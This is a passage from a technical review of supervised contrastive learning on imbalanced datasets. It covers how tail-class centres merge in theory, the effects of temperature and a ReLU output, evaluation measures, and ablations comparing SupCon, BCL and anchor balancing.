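The two angles are not independent. Each tail centre has a component $\cos\theta_1$ along the head centre's direction and a perpendicular component of length $\sin\theta_1$. The tail centres are as far apart as possible when the perpendicular components form a regular simplex of $K-1$ points, whose cosines are $-1/(K-2)$. Adding the two contributions gives

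$$\cos\theta_2 = \cos^2\theta_1 - \frac{\sin^2\theta_1}{K-2} = \frac{(K-1)\cos^2\theta_1 - 1}{K-2}$$

Substituting this into $f$ leaves a function of $\cos\theta_1$ alone. Yi and colleagues prove that it is convex, so it has a single minimum, and that the minimum moves towards 180 degrees as $r$ grows:

- At $r = 1$, all $K$ centres form the regular simplex.
- At $r < 1$, the centre of class 1 is closer to the others than in the simplex, and the others are further from each other.
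- Between $r = 1$ and a critical ratio $R$, the head centre is further from the tail centres than in the simplex, and the tail centres are closer together.
- At $r \ge R$, $\theta_1$ is 180 degrees and $\theta_2$ is zero, so all tail centres coincide opposite the head centre.

The critical ratio is

$$R = \frac{-b_1+\sqrt{b_1^2+b_2}}{2(1+e^{-2})\,n}$$

with $b_1 = (K-1)(1+e^{-2}-2e^2)n-2$ and $b_2 = 8(1+e^{-2})(K-1)n\big((K-1)n-e^2\big)$. Unless the tail classes are tiny, this is close to $12.16(K-1)$. At $R$, the slope of the bound at 180 degrees changes sign. Below it, moving merged tail centres slightly apart lowers the loss, and above it any such move raises the loss.

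Yi and colleagues give an example with three classes and 50 samples in each tail class, for which $R$ is about 24. At a ratio of 10:1:1, the head centre is 149.19 degrees from each tail centre, and the tail centres are 61.63 degrees apart, about half the 120 degrees of the balanced case. At 100:1:1, the tail centres coincide. Every embedding is also at its class centre, so no classifier could then tell the two tail classes apart.

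### Why the loss favours merged tail centres

The head anchors' part of $f$ depends on $\theta_1$ but not on $\theta_2$. It falls steadily as the tail centres move away from the head centre, however close they come to each other. It is lowest when $\theta_1$ is 180 degrees, where the tail centres have to coincide because only one point on the sphere lies opposite the head centre.

The tail anchors counteract this only in part at 10:1:1, even though their loss has a term for the distance between tail classes. Minimising their part of $f$ alone gives a head-tail angle of 144 degrees and a tail-tail angle of 72 degrees, so most of the shift away from 120 degrees comes from their own loss. The head anchors account for the remaining five degrees in the head-tail angle.

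At 100:1:1, merging lowers the tail anchors' loss too. After division by the similarity to its own class, the denominator of a tail anchor has these sizes:

| Arrangement | Own class | Other tail class | Head class | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular simplex | 49 | 11 | 1,116 | 1,176 |
| Tail centres merged | 49 | 50 | 677 | 776 |

Moving a tail centre from 120 to 180 degrees away from the head centre removes 439 from the denominator. Coinciding with the other tail class adds only 39, because that class has 50 samples. The anchor's loss, which is the logarithm of the denominator, falls from 7.07 to 6.65. Giving tail anchors more weight in the sum would therefore not keep the two tail centres apart, since the tail anchors' loss is lowest when the centres merge.

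Zhan, Li and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Gradient Recalibration for Improved Visibility of Tail Classes in Supervised Contrastive Learning*. They model classes as objects that repel each other on a sphere, like electrons in the Thomson problem, and show that the stronger repulsion from head classes pushes tail classes together. They study node classification in graphs, so the mechanism is not specific to images.

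### How dominant the head class has to be

At the critical ratio of $12.16(K-1)$, the head class has about 12 times as many samples as all tail classes combined, or 92.4% of the data, whatever the number of classes.

*Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar figure by a different method. For a form of InfoNCE without a temperature, it proves that the tail centres merge whenever the head class makes up at least 92.92% of the data, regardless of the number of classes or negatives. This threshold applies when negatives come from the whole dataset, and it rises to 94.38% when they come only from other classes. Both thresholds are sufficient but not necessary, so the centres could merge at a somewhat smaller head class share.

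The standard benchmarks are far from this. The largest class makes up about 4.5% of CIFAR-100-LT and 1.1% of ImageNet-LT. Both have many head classes, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Yi and colleagues leave it open because the number of distinct angles grows quickly with the number of distinct class sizes.

Nguyen and colleagues show that the loss is a convex function of the matrix of cosines between centres, so a standard solver can still find the one best matrix, and therefore the angles, for any list of class sizes. Their proof assumes an embedding with at least $K-1$ dimensions. They also prove that classes of equal size are interchangeable in the solution.

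Vock, Duchesnay and Dufumier (2026), in *A Unified Geometric Framework for Weighted Contrastive Learning*, extend the theory for SupCon to every temperature. If the embedding has at least as many dimensions as there are classes, SupCon has only one best arrangement, apart from rotations and reflections. In it, each class collapses to a point, and the angle between two centres depends on the sizes of the two classes. In simulations with ten classes whose sizes ran from 1 to 10, the cosines between centres became uneven, as predicted, and the smaller classes were grouped more closely.

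Together, these results are fairly strong evidence for the direction of the distortion, at least for an encoder that reaches the optimum. They don't show that class centres are likely to merge completely on real datasets.

### The same example at temperature 0.1

The theorem of Yi and colleagues sets the temperature to 1, but Khosla and colleagues trained SupCon at 0.1. Even FeatRecon, which Yi and colleagues base on their theorem, uses 0.1 for the smallest class on the CIFAR benchmarks.

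Restoring the temperature means replacing each $e^{x-1}$ in the bound with $e^{(x-1)/\tau}$. The result of Vock and colleagues justifies keeping the rest of the set-up, because classes still collapse and equal tail classes still have equal angles. For the 100:1:1 example at $\tau = 0.1$, the function to minimise is

$$5000\log\big(4999+100\,e^{10(x-1)}\big)+100\log\big(49+50\,e^{20(x^2-1)}+5000\,e^{10(x-1)}\big)$$

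where $x$ is the cosine between the head centre and a tail centre. Its minimum is at $x = -0.615$. The table gives the corresponding angles at this and other temperatures. Only the row for temperature 1 comes from Yi and colleagues; the others are a recalculation made here with their bound.

| Temperature | Head-tail angle | Tail-tail angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180° | 0° |
| 0.5 | 159° | 43° |
| 0.2 | 135° | 90° |
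| 0.1 | 128° | 104° |
| 0.07 | 126° | 109° |
| Regular simplex | 120° | 120° |

At a temperature of 0.1, the tail centres are 16 degrees closer together than in the regular simplex, but they do not merge. In this example, they merge only at temperatures of at least 0.61. At low temperatures, the critical ratio is approximately $2(K-1)e^{2/\tau}$, or about 1.9 billion to one for three classes at $\tau = 0.1$.

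The reason is the trade-off between the number of negatives and their nearness. At $\tau = 0.1$, a tail anchor in the regular simplex has a denominator of 49.002, almost all of it from its own class. Its 5,000 head negatives are so far away that they add almost nothing to the denominator, so moving further from them would barely lower the loss. Merging with the other tail class would roughly double the denominator, to 99, and raise the anchor's loss by 0.70. At temperature 1, the same merger lowered the loss by 0.42.

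The low-temperature optimum also predicts the class centres of trained encoders less reliably than its precise angles suggest. Going from the regular simplex to the best arrangement lowers a tail anchor's loss by only about 0.00002, so image content and training length may affect where the centres settle more than class counts do.

The number of classes also matters. The next table applies the same calculation to three layouts, each with 5,000 samples per head class and 50 per tail class.

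| Classes | Regular simplex | Tail-tail angle at τ = 1 | Tail-tail angle at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head, 2 tail | 120° | 0° | 104° |
| 1 head, 99 tail | 91° | 80° | 90° |
| 5 head, 5 tail | 96° | 76° | 81° |

With 99 tail classes, a single head class barely changes the angles at $\tau = 0.1$. With five head classes, the tail centres don't merge even at $\tau = 1$, because the head centres point in different directions and no position on the sphere is opposite all of them. But lowering the temperature does less to reduce the distortion, and at $\tau = 0.1$ the tail centres are still 15 degrees closer together than in the regular simplex. The five-head layout is closer to the benchmarks, so the three-class example overstates the risk of complete collapse but may also overstate how well a low temperature protects the tail.

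### One batch and a free encoder

The calculation also assumes that one batch holds all the data. Each tail anchor then has 49 positives from other images of its class, and every pair of classes appears together in every step. Random batches rarely provide such positives for the smallest classes. Jeong and colleagues also assume that each batch contains every class, but acknowledge that this is generally infeasible with many classes. They take the optimum to indicate the direction in which the loss tends to move the centres.

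The theory also assumes that the encoder can place every image anywhere on the sphere. A real encoder has to use the same features for all images, so a rare bird that resembles a common one may stay close to it even if the best arrangement would separate them. The predicted arrangement may not exist if the sphere has too few dimensions for the number of classes, as on iNaturalist.

The positions of the training centres are not enough to predict accuracy, because even an encoder that reached the optimum would do so only on its training images. A tail class with five images gives a poor estimate of where other images of that class will land. Yi and colleagues call this the distribution gap, and warn that spacing the training centres evenly can leave test images of different classes overlapping and can push the true centre of a tail class towards a head class.

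### Restoring symmetry with a ReLU

Kini, Vakilian and colleagues (2023), in *Symmetric Neural-Collapse Representations with Supervised Contrastive Loss*, remove the effect of class size on the optimum by adding a ReLU at the network's output, just before the embeddings are rescaled to length one. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so no two embeddings can be more than 90 degrees apart. They prove that, for any class sizes, SupCon is then lowest if and only if each class collapses to a point and all class centres are perpendicular to each other.

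Without the ReLU, the centres can't all be opposite each other, so widening one angle may narrow another, and class sizes determine which angles matter most. The ReLU limits the angles to 90 degrees, which all pairs can reach at once. Larger classes still carry more weight in the loss, but every term is then at its minimum. Nguyen and colleagues extend this result to a broad family of contrastive losses.

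With many classes, perpendicular centres differ negligibly from a regular simplex. They need at least as many dimensions as there are classes, one more than the simplex needs. A standard ResNet already ends in a ReLU, so its features are non-negative, but SupCon usually acts on the output of a projection network, which can have negative entries.

Kini and colleagues tested the prediction by training a ResNet-18 on MNIST handwritten digits, with five large and five small classes. With the ReLU, the class centres became perpendicular at imbalance ratios of 1, 10 and 100. Without it, their arrangement changed drastically as the ratio grew. The experiments used a standard temperature of 0.1, so the distortion appears in trained networks at that setting. This is consistent with the calculation for five head and five tail classes, although they show the change in a picture and don't report the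 angles.

The ReLU also relaxes the one-batch assumption. With it, perpendicular centres minimise the loss of every batch at once, which no single arrangement does without the ReLU. This solution is unique under two conditions. Every pair of classes must meet in at least one batch, and shared batches must connect all samples of each class, either directly or through other samples of that class.

These conditions mattered when Kini and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. The centres did not become perpendicular when the batches stayed fixed, especially at high imbalance. Reshuffling the data every epoch brought them closer to perpendicular. Adding one fixed example of each class to every batch made the centres converge quickly and steadily, even without reshuffling. On ImageNet-LT, this would add 1,000 images to a batch of 256.

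Accuracy improved much less than the geometry did. Kini and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with and without a ReLU after the projection network. They then discarded the projection network and assigned each test image to the class with the nearest centre.

| Imbalance in CIFAR-100 | Without ReLU | With ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.17 ± 0.23 | 72.32 ± 0.60 |
| 10, two class sizes | 56.58 ± 0.50 | 58.16 ± 0.76 |
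| 10, long-tailed | 57.10 ± 1.04 | 57.88 ± 1.05 |
| 100, two class sizes | 43.49 ± 0.30 | 43.80 ± 0.25 |
| 100, long-tailed | 37.19 ± 2.50 | 39.71 ± 0.09 |

The largest gain, 2.5 points, is about as large as the uncertainty in the result without the ReLU. If skewed centres were the main reason for low accuracy on imbalanced data, making them symmetric should have helped more. The test is inconclusive, though, because the ReLU makes the centres symmetric after the projection, while the classifier uses features from before the projection. Kini and colleagues claim only that the ReLU does not reduce accuracy.

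### Merging under cross-entropy

Tail classes can also merge without any contrastive loss. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) analyses a simplified model of networks trained with cross-entropy, in which the last layer holds one weight vector per class. The model treats the last-layer features as free variables and limits the size of features and weights. Above a finite imbalance ratio, the weight vectors of all small classes become identical, an effect called minority collapse. When a VGG13 network was trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 with seven large and three small classes, the small classes' vectors merged at close to the predicted ratio. Unlike the theorem of Yi and colleagues, this result covers several large classes. It concerns the classifier's weight vectors rather than class centres on a sphere, so the two critical ratios aren't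 directly comparable. Still, if tail classes merge in a network trained with both losses, the contrastive loss is not necessarily the cause.

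## Measuring the damage and testing whether majority negatives cause it

Unequal class counts distort the lowest-loss arrangement of class centres, but a trained encoder may never reach that arrangement, and the distortion may reduce accuracy only slightly. Measurements on held-out images show how badly an encoder is damaged. Finding the cause requires experiments that change the negatives without changing the tail images. With only two classes, SupCon fails badly on skewed data, but having too many majority positives explains this better than majority negatives do. On benchmarks with many classes, giving every negative class equal weight has barely changed accuracy by itself.

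### What to measure on held-out images

Accuracy on the many, medium and few groups, from a probe trained on balanced labels, shows which classes the encoder handles badly. The few group of ImageNet-LT has 6,800 test images, so at 36% accuracy the sampling error is about 0.6 points, although two encoders tested on the same images share part of it. Recording the predicted class of each misclassified tail image also helps. If most of these predictions are other tail classes, the tail classes may have merged, whereas predictions of head classes suggest that head classes have spread over the tail classes.

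Measuring the angles between class centres tests the geometric prediction directly. Each centre is the average of a class's held-out embeddings, rescaled to length one, and the cosine of the angle between two centres is their dot product. With 1,000 classes, the average angle stays close to 90 degrees even if every tail class has merged with one neighbour, so the angle from each tail centre to its nearest other centre is more informative. Some classes are close because they look alike, so these angles should be compared with those for the same classes in an encoder trained on balanced data. The loss acts on the projected points, but the classifier usually uses the encoder's output, so the angles are worth measuring in both places.

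The spread within a class shows how tightly its embeddings cluster. Jeong and colleagues define it for class $y$, with $n$ embeddings of length one and mean $\bar z_y$, as

$$V_y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in y} \|z_i - \bar z_y\|^2 = 1 - \|\bar z_y\|^2$$

On average, this formula gives $(n-1)/n$ times the true spread, which is 20% too low with five training images and 2% too low with 50 test images. Measuring on training images can therefore make a tail class look tighter than it is, even without overfitting.

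A small spread is useful only if the classes are also separated, because every $V_y$ is close to zero when all embeddings sit at nearly the same point. In their synthetic experiment, Jeong and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the spread by the total variance of all embeddings. If the classes are thoroughly mixed, nearly all the variance is within classes, so the ratio is close to 1 however close together the embeddings are.

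Neighbourhood consistency measures the overlap between classes without using centres at all. Mildenberger, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *A Tale of Two Classes*, call it class alignment consistency. For each embedding $x$, they take the set $R(x)$ of its nearest neighbours, which make up 5% of all views, and count how many have the same label $y$:

$$\text{CAC} = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{x \in W} \frac{1}{|R(x)|} \sum_{x' \in R(x)} \mathbb{1}\big[y(x') = y(x)\big]$$

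Here $W$ is the set of all views. If the classes are completely mixed, the expected score is the sum of their squared shares. This is 50% for two equal classes but 98% for a 99:1 split, so a high score on skewed data may not show that the classes are separated. The evaluation set should therefore be balanced.

The neighbourhood also needs to be smaller when there are many classes. On the balanced test set of ImageNet-LT, 5% of the images is 2,500, but each image has only 49 others of its class, so even a perfect encoder would score about 2%. Ten or twenty neighbours would be more sensible there.

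### SupCon with two classes

Mildenberger and colleagues made three two-class datasets from iNaturalist 2021: oaks against flowering plants, bees against wasps, and hoofed mammals against carnivores. The minority class made up 50%, 5% or 1% of the training images, and they kept the total number of images fixed. They trained a ResNet-50 with each loss, then fitted a linear classifier on a small balanced subset of the training data. They tested the classifier on a balanced test set, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

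| Dataset | Training loss | 50% minority | 5% minority | 1% minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | Weighted cross-entropy | 81.1 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| Plants | SupCon | 93.7 ± 0.6 | 56.2 ± 1.6 | 54.4 ± 2.0 |
| Plants | SupCon for minority anchors only | – | 89.8 ± 0.6 | 85.4 ± 0.5 |
| Insects | Weighted cross-entropy | 82.4 | 63.4 | 62.8 |
| Insects | SupCon | 93.3 ± 0.1 | 62.6 ± 0.9 | 56.4 ± 0.1 |
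| Insects | SupCon for minority anchors only | – | 82.8 ± 1.1 | 78.8 ± 0.8 |
| Mammals | Weighted cross-entropy | 70.7 | 61.9 | 57.3 |
| Mammals | SupCon | 80.8 ± 1.2 | 54.4 ± 1.6 | 56.9 ± 1.8 |
| Mammals | SupCon for minority anchors only | – | 77.9 ± 0.9 | 75.3 ± 0.5 |

This comparison changes only the class ratio and keeps the amount of data fixed, which the standard benchmarks don't do. When the minority share falls from 50% to 1%, SupCon loses 24 to 39 points, while weighted cross-entropy, which gives rare-class errors more weight, loses 13 to 21. SupCon starts ahead by about 10 points or more and ends up 0.4 to 7.5 points behind. Mildenberger and colleagues report that weighted cross-entropy overtakes it at a minority share of around 20%.

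Medical images show a similar pattern. The measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On heart scans from the UK Biobank, where 4% of cases are infarctions, SupCon scores 61.9 and weighted cross-entropy 72.4. On X-rays, 21% of which show fractures, SupCon scores 84.8 and weighted cross-entropy 79.8.

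### Why the usual measures miss this collapse

As the imbalance grew, SupCon's embeddings on the plants dataset clustered in a small region where the two classes mixed. The usual alignment measures didn't detect this. Sample alignment distance is the average distance between two views of the same image, and class alignment distance is the average distance between embeddings in the same class. Both stayed close to zero at every class ratio, which normally indicates a good encoder. Neither measure includes distances between classes, so embeddings that all sit at one point get a perfect score.

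Two measures that compare distances within and between samples or classes did detect the collapse. Neighbourhood consistency fell to nearly 50%, the level that random mixing would give on balanced data. Sample alignment accuracy is the fraction of images whose two views are closer to each other than to any view of another image. It fell to zero, so the encoder no longer distinguished individual images either.

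Uniformity, which Mildenberger and colleagues compute with $t = 1$, has a different weakness with two classes. If each class collapses to a point and the two points are opposite each other, half of the pairs have distance 0 and half have distance 2, so the score is $\log(0.5 + 0.5e^{-4}) \approx -0.67$. An encoder that scatters images evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, regardless of class, scores about −2. Lower scores are better, so this encoder beats the one that separates the classes perfectly.

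Across all the methods and datasets tested, neighbourhood consistency accounted for 69% of the variation in probe accuracy ($R^2 = 0.69$), while the older measures accounted for almost none. Within single datasets, the average $R^2$ was between 0.15 and 0.3 for the older measures and between 0.45 and 0.65 for the two new ones. Neighbourhood consistency is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't identify the cause of the damage, and how well it works with hundreds of classes is not yet established.

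### Majority positives rather than majority negatives

The theory of Yi and colleagues predicts that the centres of tail classes merge, which can't explain the two-class collapse because there is only one tail class. The arrangement of two classes that minimises the SupCon loss also doesn't depend on their sizes. Each class's part of the loss falls as the centres move apart, so the loss is always lowest when they are opposite each other. The encoder evidently fails to reach this arrangement.

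Uneven shares among the negative classes can't be the reason, because a minority anchor's negatives all come from the majority class even when the data is balanced. What does change is the strength of the push. If all embeddings are equally similar and a fraction $p$ of them belong to the minority, negatives make up about $p$ of the denominator for a majority anchor and $1-p$ for a minority anchor. Averaged over all anchors, the push between the classes is

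$$(1-p)\,p + p\,(1-p) = 2p(1-p)$$

This is 0.5 for balanced classes, 0.095 at a 5% minority share and 0.02 at 1%. The average force separating the classes is therefore 25 times weaker at 1% than on balanced data. Most anchors belong to the majority and have hardly any negatives.

In a related explanation, Mildenberger and colleagues prove that the gradient in the network's last layer has an upper bound inversely proportional to the anchor's number of positives. When the majority class fills the batch, its anchors have so many positives that they soon stop producing useful updates, and the embeddings drift towards a single point.

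Their main repair tests whether majority negatives cause the collapse. It keeps SupCon for minority anchors but uses InfoNCE for majority anchors, so that different majority images now push each other apart. This adds majority negatives for majority anchors and leaves those for minority anchors unchanged. Accuracy on plants at 1% rises from 54.4% to 85.4%. If majority negatives had caused the collapse, this change should not have fixed it.

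Limiting the number of positives also works. With three positives, k-positive contrastive learning (KCL), a variant of SupCon, reaches 81.1% on the same task. BCL, which averages negatives by class and adds prototypes, reaches 71.3%.

These runs also give a rough idea of how much of the accuracy drop comes from the loss function and how much from the shortage of minority images. On plants, SupCon falls by 39.3 points between the balanced data and the 1% version, and the repair recovers 31.0 of them on the same skewed data. The other 8.3 may come from having 50 times fewer minority images, or from faults that the repair doesn't fix. The repair recovers 22.4 of 36.9 points on insects and 18.4 of 23.9 on mammals. The loss function causes most of the drop in this setting, but few long-tailed datasets have a class that fills 95% or more of every batch.

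### Merged tail classes in a trained encoder

Testing for tail-centre collapse takes at least three classes. In *Targeted Supervised Contrastive Learning for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2021) trained encoders on planes, cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, using a two-dimensional output so that the embeddings lie on a circle. On balanced data, the three class centres were evenly spaced. At a ratio of 100:1:1, the two tail classes started to merge, and the boundary between them disappeared. The plots show test images, so the merging is not limited to memorised training data.

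The result matches the predicted direction, but it's weaker evidence for Yi and colleagues' theorem than it looks. Li and colleagues trained with KCL, which the theorem doesn't cover. If the class names are listed in the same order as the ratio, the tail classes were cats and dogs, which are hard to tell apart with few images under any loss. At a temperature of 0.1, SupCon's best arrangement for a 100:1:1 split keeps the tail centres about 104 degrees apart, so a complete merger at that temperature would need another cause.

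Li and colleagues attribute the merger to weighting, because most of the loss depends on the distance between the head class and the tail classes, and very little on the distance between the two tail classes. In support, a loss that draws each class towards its own fixed target kept the centres evenly spaced on the same data and gave higher test accuracy. There were therefore enough tail images to keep the classes apart. But the fixed targets change the attraction as well as the repulsion, so their success doesn't show that head negatives caused the merger.

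Jeong and colleagues ran a similar experiment with three random ImageNet classes in the ratio 1000:10:1 and a small two-layer network. The class centres formed a regular simplex only when the loss balanced both the negatives and the anchors. Balancing the negatives alone left the angles between centres uneven. This agrees with their proof that the simplex is not BCL's optimum when class sizes differ. Zhu and colleagues had earlier claimed to prove that it is, but their proof averaged over all samples at once and so did not account for how many anchors each class supplies.

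### Training with three, five and seven negatives

One way to test the effect of negatives is to change how many the loss uses. In *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning*, Hieu and Ledent took 5,000 images each from MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with one class holding about half of them and the other nine shrinking exponentially. Every training example consists of an anchor, one positive of the same class and $k$ negatives, and its loss is

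$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \exp\big(z \cdot z_j^- - z \cdot z^+\big)\Big)$$

They compared two ways of estimating the average of this loss from a limited set of labelled images. Their older estimator draws negatives only from other classes. It computes the average loss for each class and weights the classes by their share of the data. The newer one also allows negatives from the anchor's own class (class collisions) and then subtracts an estimate of their effect. The correction uses the probability that an example contains at least one collision,

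$$c = 1 - \sum_r \rho_r (1-\rho_r)^k$$

where $\rho_r$ is the share of class $r$ in the data. The purpose of the newer estimator is theoretical. Its error bound depends mainly on $k$, whereas the older one's can grow with the number of classes.

After training, Hieu and Ledent fitted a linear classifier and scored it on the five rarest classes. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1.

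| Negatives | MNIST, older | MNIST, newer | FashionMNIST, older | FashionMNIST, newer | CIFAR-10, older | CIFAR-10, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

As the number of negatives grows, the older estimator does much worse on MNIST, and both estimators do worse on FashionMNIST. But the newer estimator stays level on MNIST, and neither declines steadily on CIFAR-10. Hieu and Ledent's claim that all performance measures deteriorate with more negatives is therefore stronger than their results support. They give no standard deviations, so it's hard to tell how much of the variation is noise.

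The decline also provides little evidence about head negatives in particular, because with the older estimator the largest class supplies about half of a rare-class anchor's negatives at every setting.

With a small convolutional network, the number of negatives looks even less decisive. On FashionMNIST, the newer estimator's F1 score rose from 0.42 with three negatives to 0.89 with five. Hieu and Ledent also trained this network with ordinary SupCon, which uses the rest of the batch as negatives. It scored 0.98 on MNIST and 0.87 on FashionMNIST, and its 0.68 was the best result on skewed CIFAR-10, so a large number of negatives evidently doesn't have to ruin an encoder on skewed data.

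The gap between the two estimators is more revealing, because it reflects how the anchors are weighted. The newer estimator's sampling procedure allows collisions only for classes whose share of the data exceeds roughly $3c/k$. With three negatives this threshold is $c$, which is at least 0.52 when one of ten classes holds half the data. No class is that large, so the procedure draws no collisions. The two estimators then use the same kinds of examples and, apart from a common factor, differ only in a weight of about $(1-\rho_r)^3$. With this weight, an example with an anchor from the largest class counts about one eighth as much as one with an anchor from the rarest class.

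With three negatives, the score rose from 0.78 to 0.92 on MNIST and from 0.56 to 0.75 on FashionMNIST. The composition of the negatives was the same, so unless the rise was chance, it came from reducing the weight of majority anchors. Hieu and Ledent note that their procedure favours tail classes and don't claim this as a new idea.

### Changing the balance of the negatives

A more direct test keeps the same images and changes how much weight each class has in the loss. Zhu and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 100. All their runs used a logit-adjusted classifier and lasted 400 epochs.

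| Contrastive branch | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.8 |
| SupCon | 52.4 |
| SupCon with negatives averaged by class | 52.0 |
| SupCon with a prototype for every class | 52.3 |
| Both changes (BCL) | 53.9 |

Averaging by class removes the head classes' numerical advantage among the negatives in a batch. If this advantage were the main problem, averaging alone should raise accuracy, but accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Accuracy rose, by 1.5 points, only when every class also had a prototype.

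A plausible reason is that averaging within a batch can't make up for absent classes. In random batches of 256 images from CIFAR-100-LT, the smallest class appears in only about one ninth as many batches as the largest. When a tail class does appear, its one image gets the weight of a whole class. Adding prototypes puts every class in every batch, so averaging can cover them all.

The results fit this explanation, but they are not very reliable. Zhu and colleagues report no standard deviations for these runs and no separate scores for the few group, so the 1.5-point gain may not have come from tail classes. Changes unrelated to class balance had effects of similar size. In 200-epoch runs, taking the class average inside the exponential instead of outside it lowered accuracy from 51.9% to 50.2%. Training BCL for 400 epochs instead of 200 raised accuracy by 2.0 points.

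Jeong and colleagues retrained models with both losses on CIFAR-100-LT, five times each. SupCon reached 51.5 ± 0.18 and BCL 51.7 ± 0.45. The 0.2-point gain is within the variation between runs, so it is not evidence that balancing the negatives helps. However, their 200-epoch runs may have been too short for BCL to show its full advantage.

### Changing the balance of the anchors

Jeong and colleagues also tested a loss in which each class's anchors have the same total weight. The table shows means and standard deviations over three runs on ImageNet-LT. Spread is the within-class spread, and smaller values mean tighter classes.

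| Loss | Spread, many | Spread, few | Accuracy, many | Accuracy, few | Accuracy, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SupCon | 0.189 | 0.357 | 65.76 ± 0.38 | 36.13 ± 0.46 | 55.78 ± 0.41 |
| Balanced negatives (BCL) | 0.167 | 0.362 | 65.83 ± 0.15 | 36.23 ± 0.06 | 56.03 ± 0.07 |
| Balanced anchors | 0.368 | 0.509 | 66.07 ± 0.12 | 36.22 ± 0.36 | 55.92 ± 0.19 |
| Balanced negatives and anchors | 0.196 | 0.339 | 66.44 ± 0.15 | 37.50 ± 0.40 | 56.64 ± 0.12 |

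Together, balancing the negatives and adding prototypes raised accuracy on the rarest classes (the few group) by 0.1 points, far less than the variation between runs. The comparison is biased in favour of balancing, because only the BCL runs had prototypes. Jeong and colleagues left them out of the SupCon runs because Zhu and colleagues had found that they lowered SupCon's accuracy.

Balancing the anchors alone had just as little effect. Doing both raised the few group by 1.4 points over SupCon and by 1.3 over BCL. The comparison with BCL is cleaner because both losses have prototypes and differ only in the weight of the anchors. The 1.3-point gain is about five times its standard error, so it's probably real, although three runs of each are too few to estimate the variation well.

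Balancing the anchors helps, but this doesn't isolate the effect of majority negatives. Reducing the weight of head anchors weakens their push on tail embeddings, but it also gives more weight to the tail anchors' own losses, including the pull towards their positives. Because the experiment changes these forces together, it shows that the head classes' weight in the overall loss matters somewhat, but not which of its effects is responsible.

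On iNaturalist, balanced negatives and prototypes had a larger effect. BCL beat SupCon by 0.9 points overall (71.3 ± 0.6 against 70.4 ± 0.3). The many group gained 1.6 points and the few group 0.9. Reducing the influence of head negatives should help tail classes most, so this pattern suggests that at least part of the gain comes from something else, such as the prototypes.

### Spread and accuracy can move separately

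As expected, few-group classes on ImageNet-LT are almost twice as spread out as many-group classes under SupCon. Balancing both negatives and anchors narrows the difference in spread from 0.168 to 0.143.

The link from spread to accuracy is much weaker. With balanced anchors alone, the spread of the few group rose from 0.357 to 0.509, but its accuracy stayed the same. In another run, Jeong and colleagues balanced negatives and anchors but used only the second view of each image as a positive. Spread was nearly equal across groups, at 0.597 for many and 0.602 for few. This run had the most even spread but the lowest accuracy, with 35.5% on the few group and 55.4% overall. Equal spread therefore does not indicate a good encoder when all classes are equally loose.

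A synthetic experiment by Jeong and colleagues leads to the same conclusion when the encoder is trained before the classifier, rather than alongside it. They drew five classes from Gaussian distributions, with 25 to 500 samples per class. The spread of the three smallest classes was 0.575 with SupCon, 0.749 with BCL and 0.438 with both kinds of balancing. Accuracy was 74.1%, 74.1% and 75.5%, respectively, with standard deviations between 2.4 and 3.1 points. The loss changed the geometry, but any effect on accuracy was too small to detect.

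### Too few tail images as a rival explanation

Tail classes may do badly because a few images show too little of how a species or object can look. If all five training photographs of a bird show it perching, reweighting negatives won't help the encoder learn what the bird looks like in flight. This gap between the training images and the class as a whole would remain even if the training class centres were perfectly placed.

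Several results favour this explanation on the large benchmarks. Under SupCon, the many group of ImageNet-LT is 29.6 points more accurate than the few group. Balancing the negatives and anchors reduces this gap only to 28.9 points, because the many group improves as well. Weighted cross-entropy, which has no such negatives, also loses 13 to 21 points in the two-class experiments when minority images become 50 times rarer.

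None of this proves that scarcity accounts for the rest. The logit-adjusted classifier in the ImageNet-LT runs may hide some of the damage from the contrastive loss. Classes in the few group might also be harder to recognise than those in the many group, even with equal numbers of images. Balancing the loss within small batches also only partly corrects the imbalance, since a class with five images still supplies anchors in only about 1% of batches.

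The tests so far vary the negatives together with something else. Making a class rarer both removes images and changes the loss. Removing head images would leave fewer head negatives, but it would also remove images from which the encoder learns general features, such as feathers and leaves. Adding prototypes changes the positives as well as the negatives. The two-class results show that skewed counts can ruin a contrastive encoder, and the ImageNet-LT ablation suggests that anchor weights matter a little. Neither measures how head negatives alone affect tail classes.

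### An experiment that would separate the two

A suitable experiment would independently vary the share of repulsion that comes from head-class negatives and the variety of tail images. ImageNet-LT is a good basis because the full ImageNet has many more images of the same tail classes.

| | Head share of the push as in SupCon | Head share reduced |
|---|---|---|
| **5 distinct images per tail class** | The ordinary long-tailed set-up | Tests the effect of head negatives |
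| **100 distinct images per tail class** | Tests the effect of scarcity | Tests whether the two effects interact |

To change only the number of different photographs per class, the sampler would draw the 100-image classes as rarely as the 5-image classes. Each image in a 100-image class would then appear one twentieth as often as an image in a 5-image class, and the numbers of tail anchors, positives and negatives in a batch would stay the same on average.

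To change only the head share, the loss would reweight the negatives of each tail anchor. Let $H$ be the sum of the exponentials over the head-class negatives in its denominator, and $T$ the sum over all other negatives. To give head classes a share $h$ of the push, multiply their terms by $w_H$ and the others by $w_T$, where

$$w_H = \frac{h\,(H+T)}{H}, \qquad w_T = \frac{(1-h)(H+T)}{T}$$

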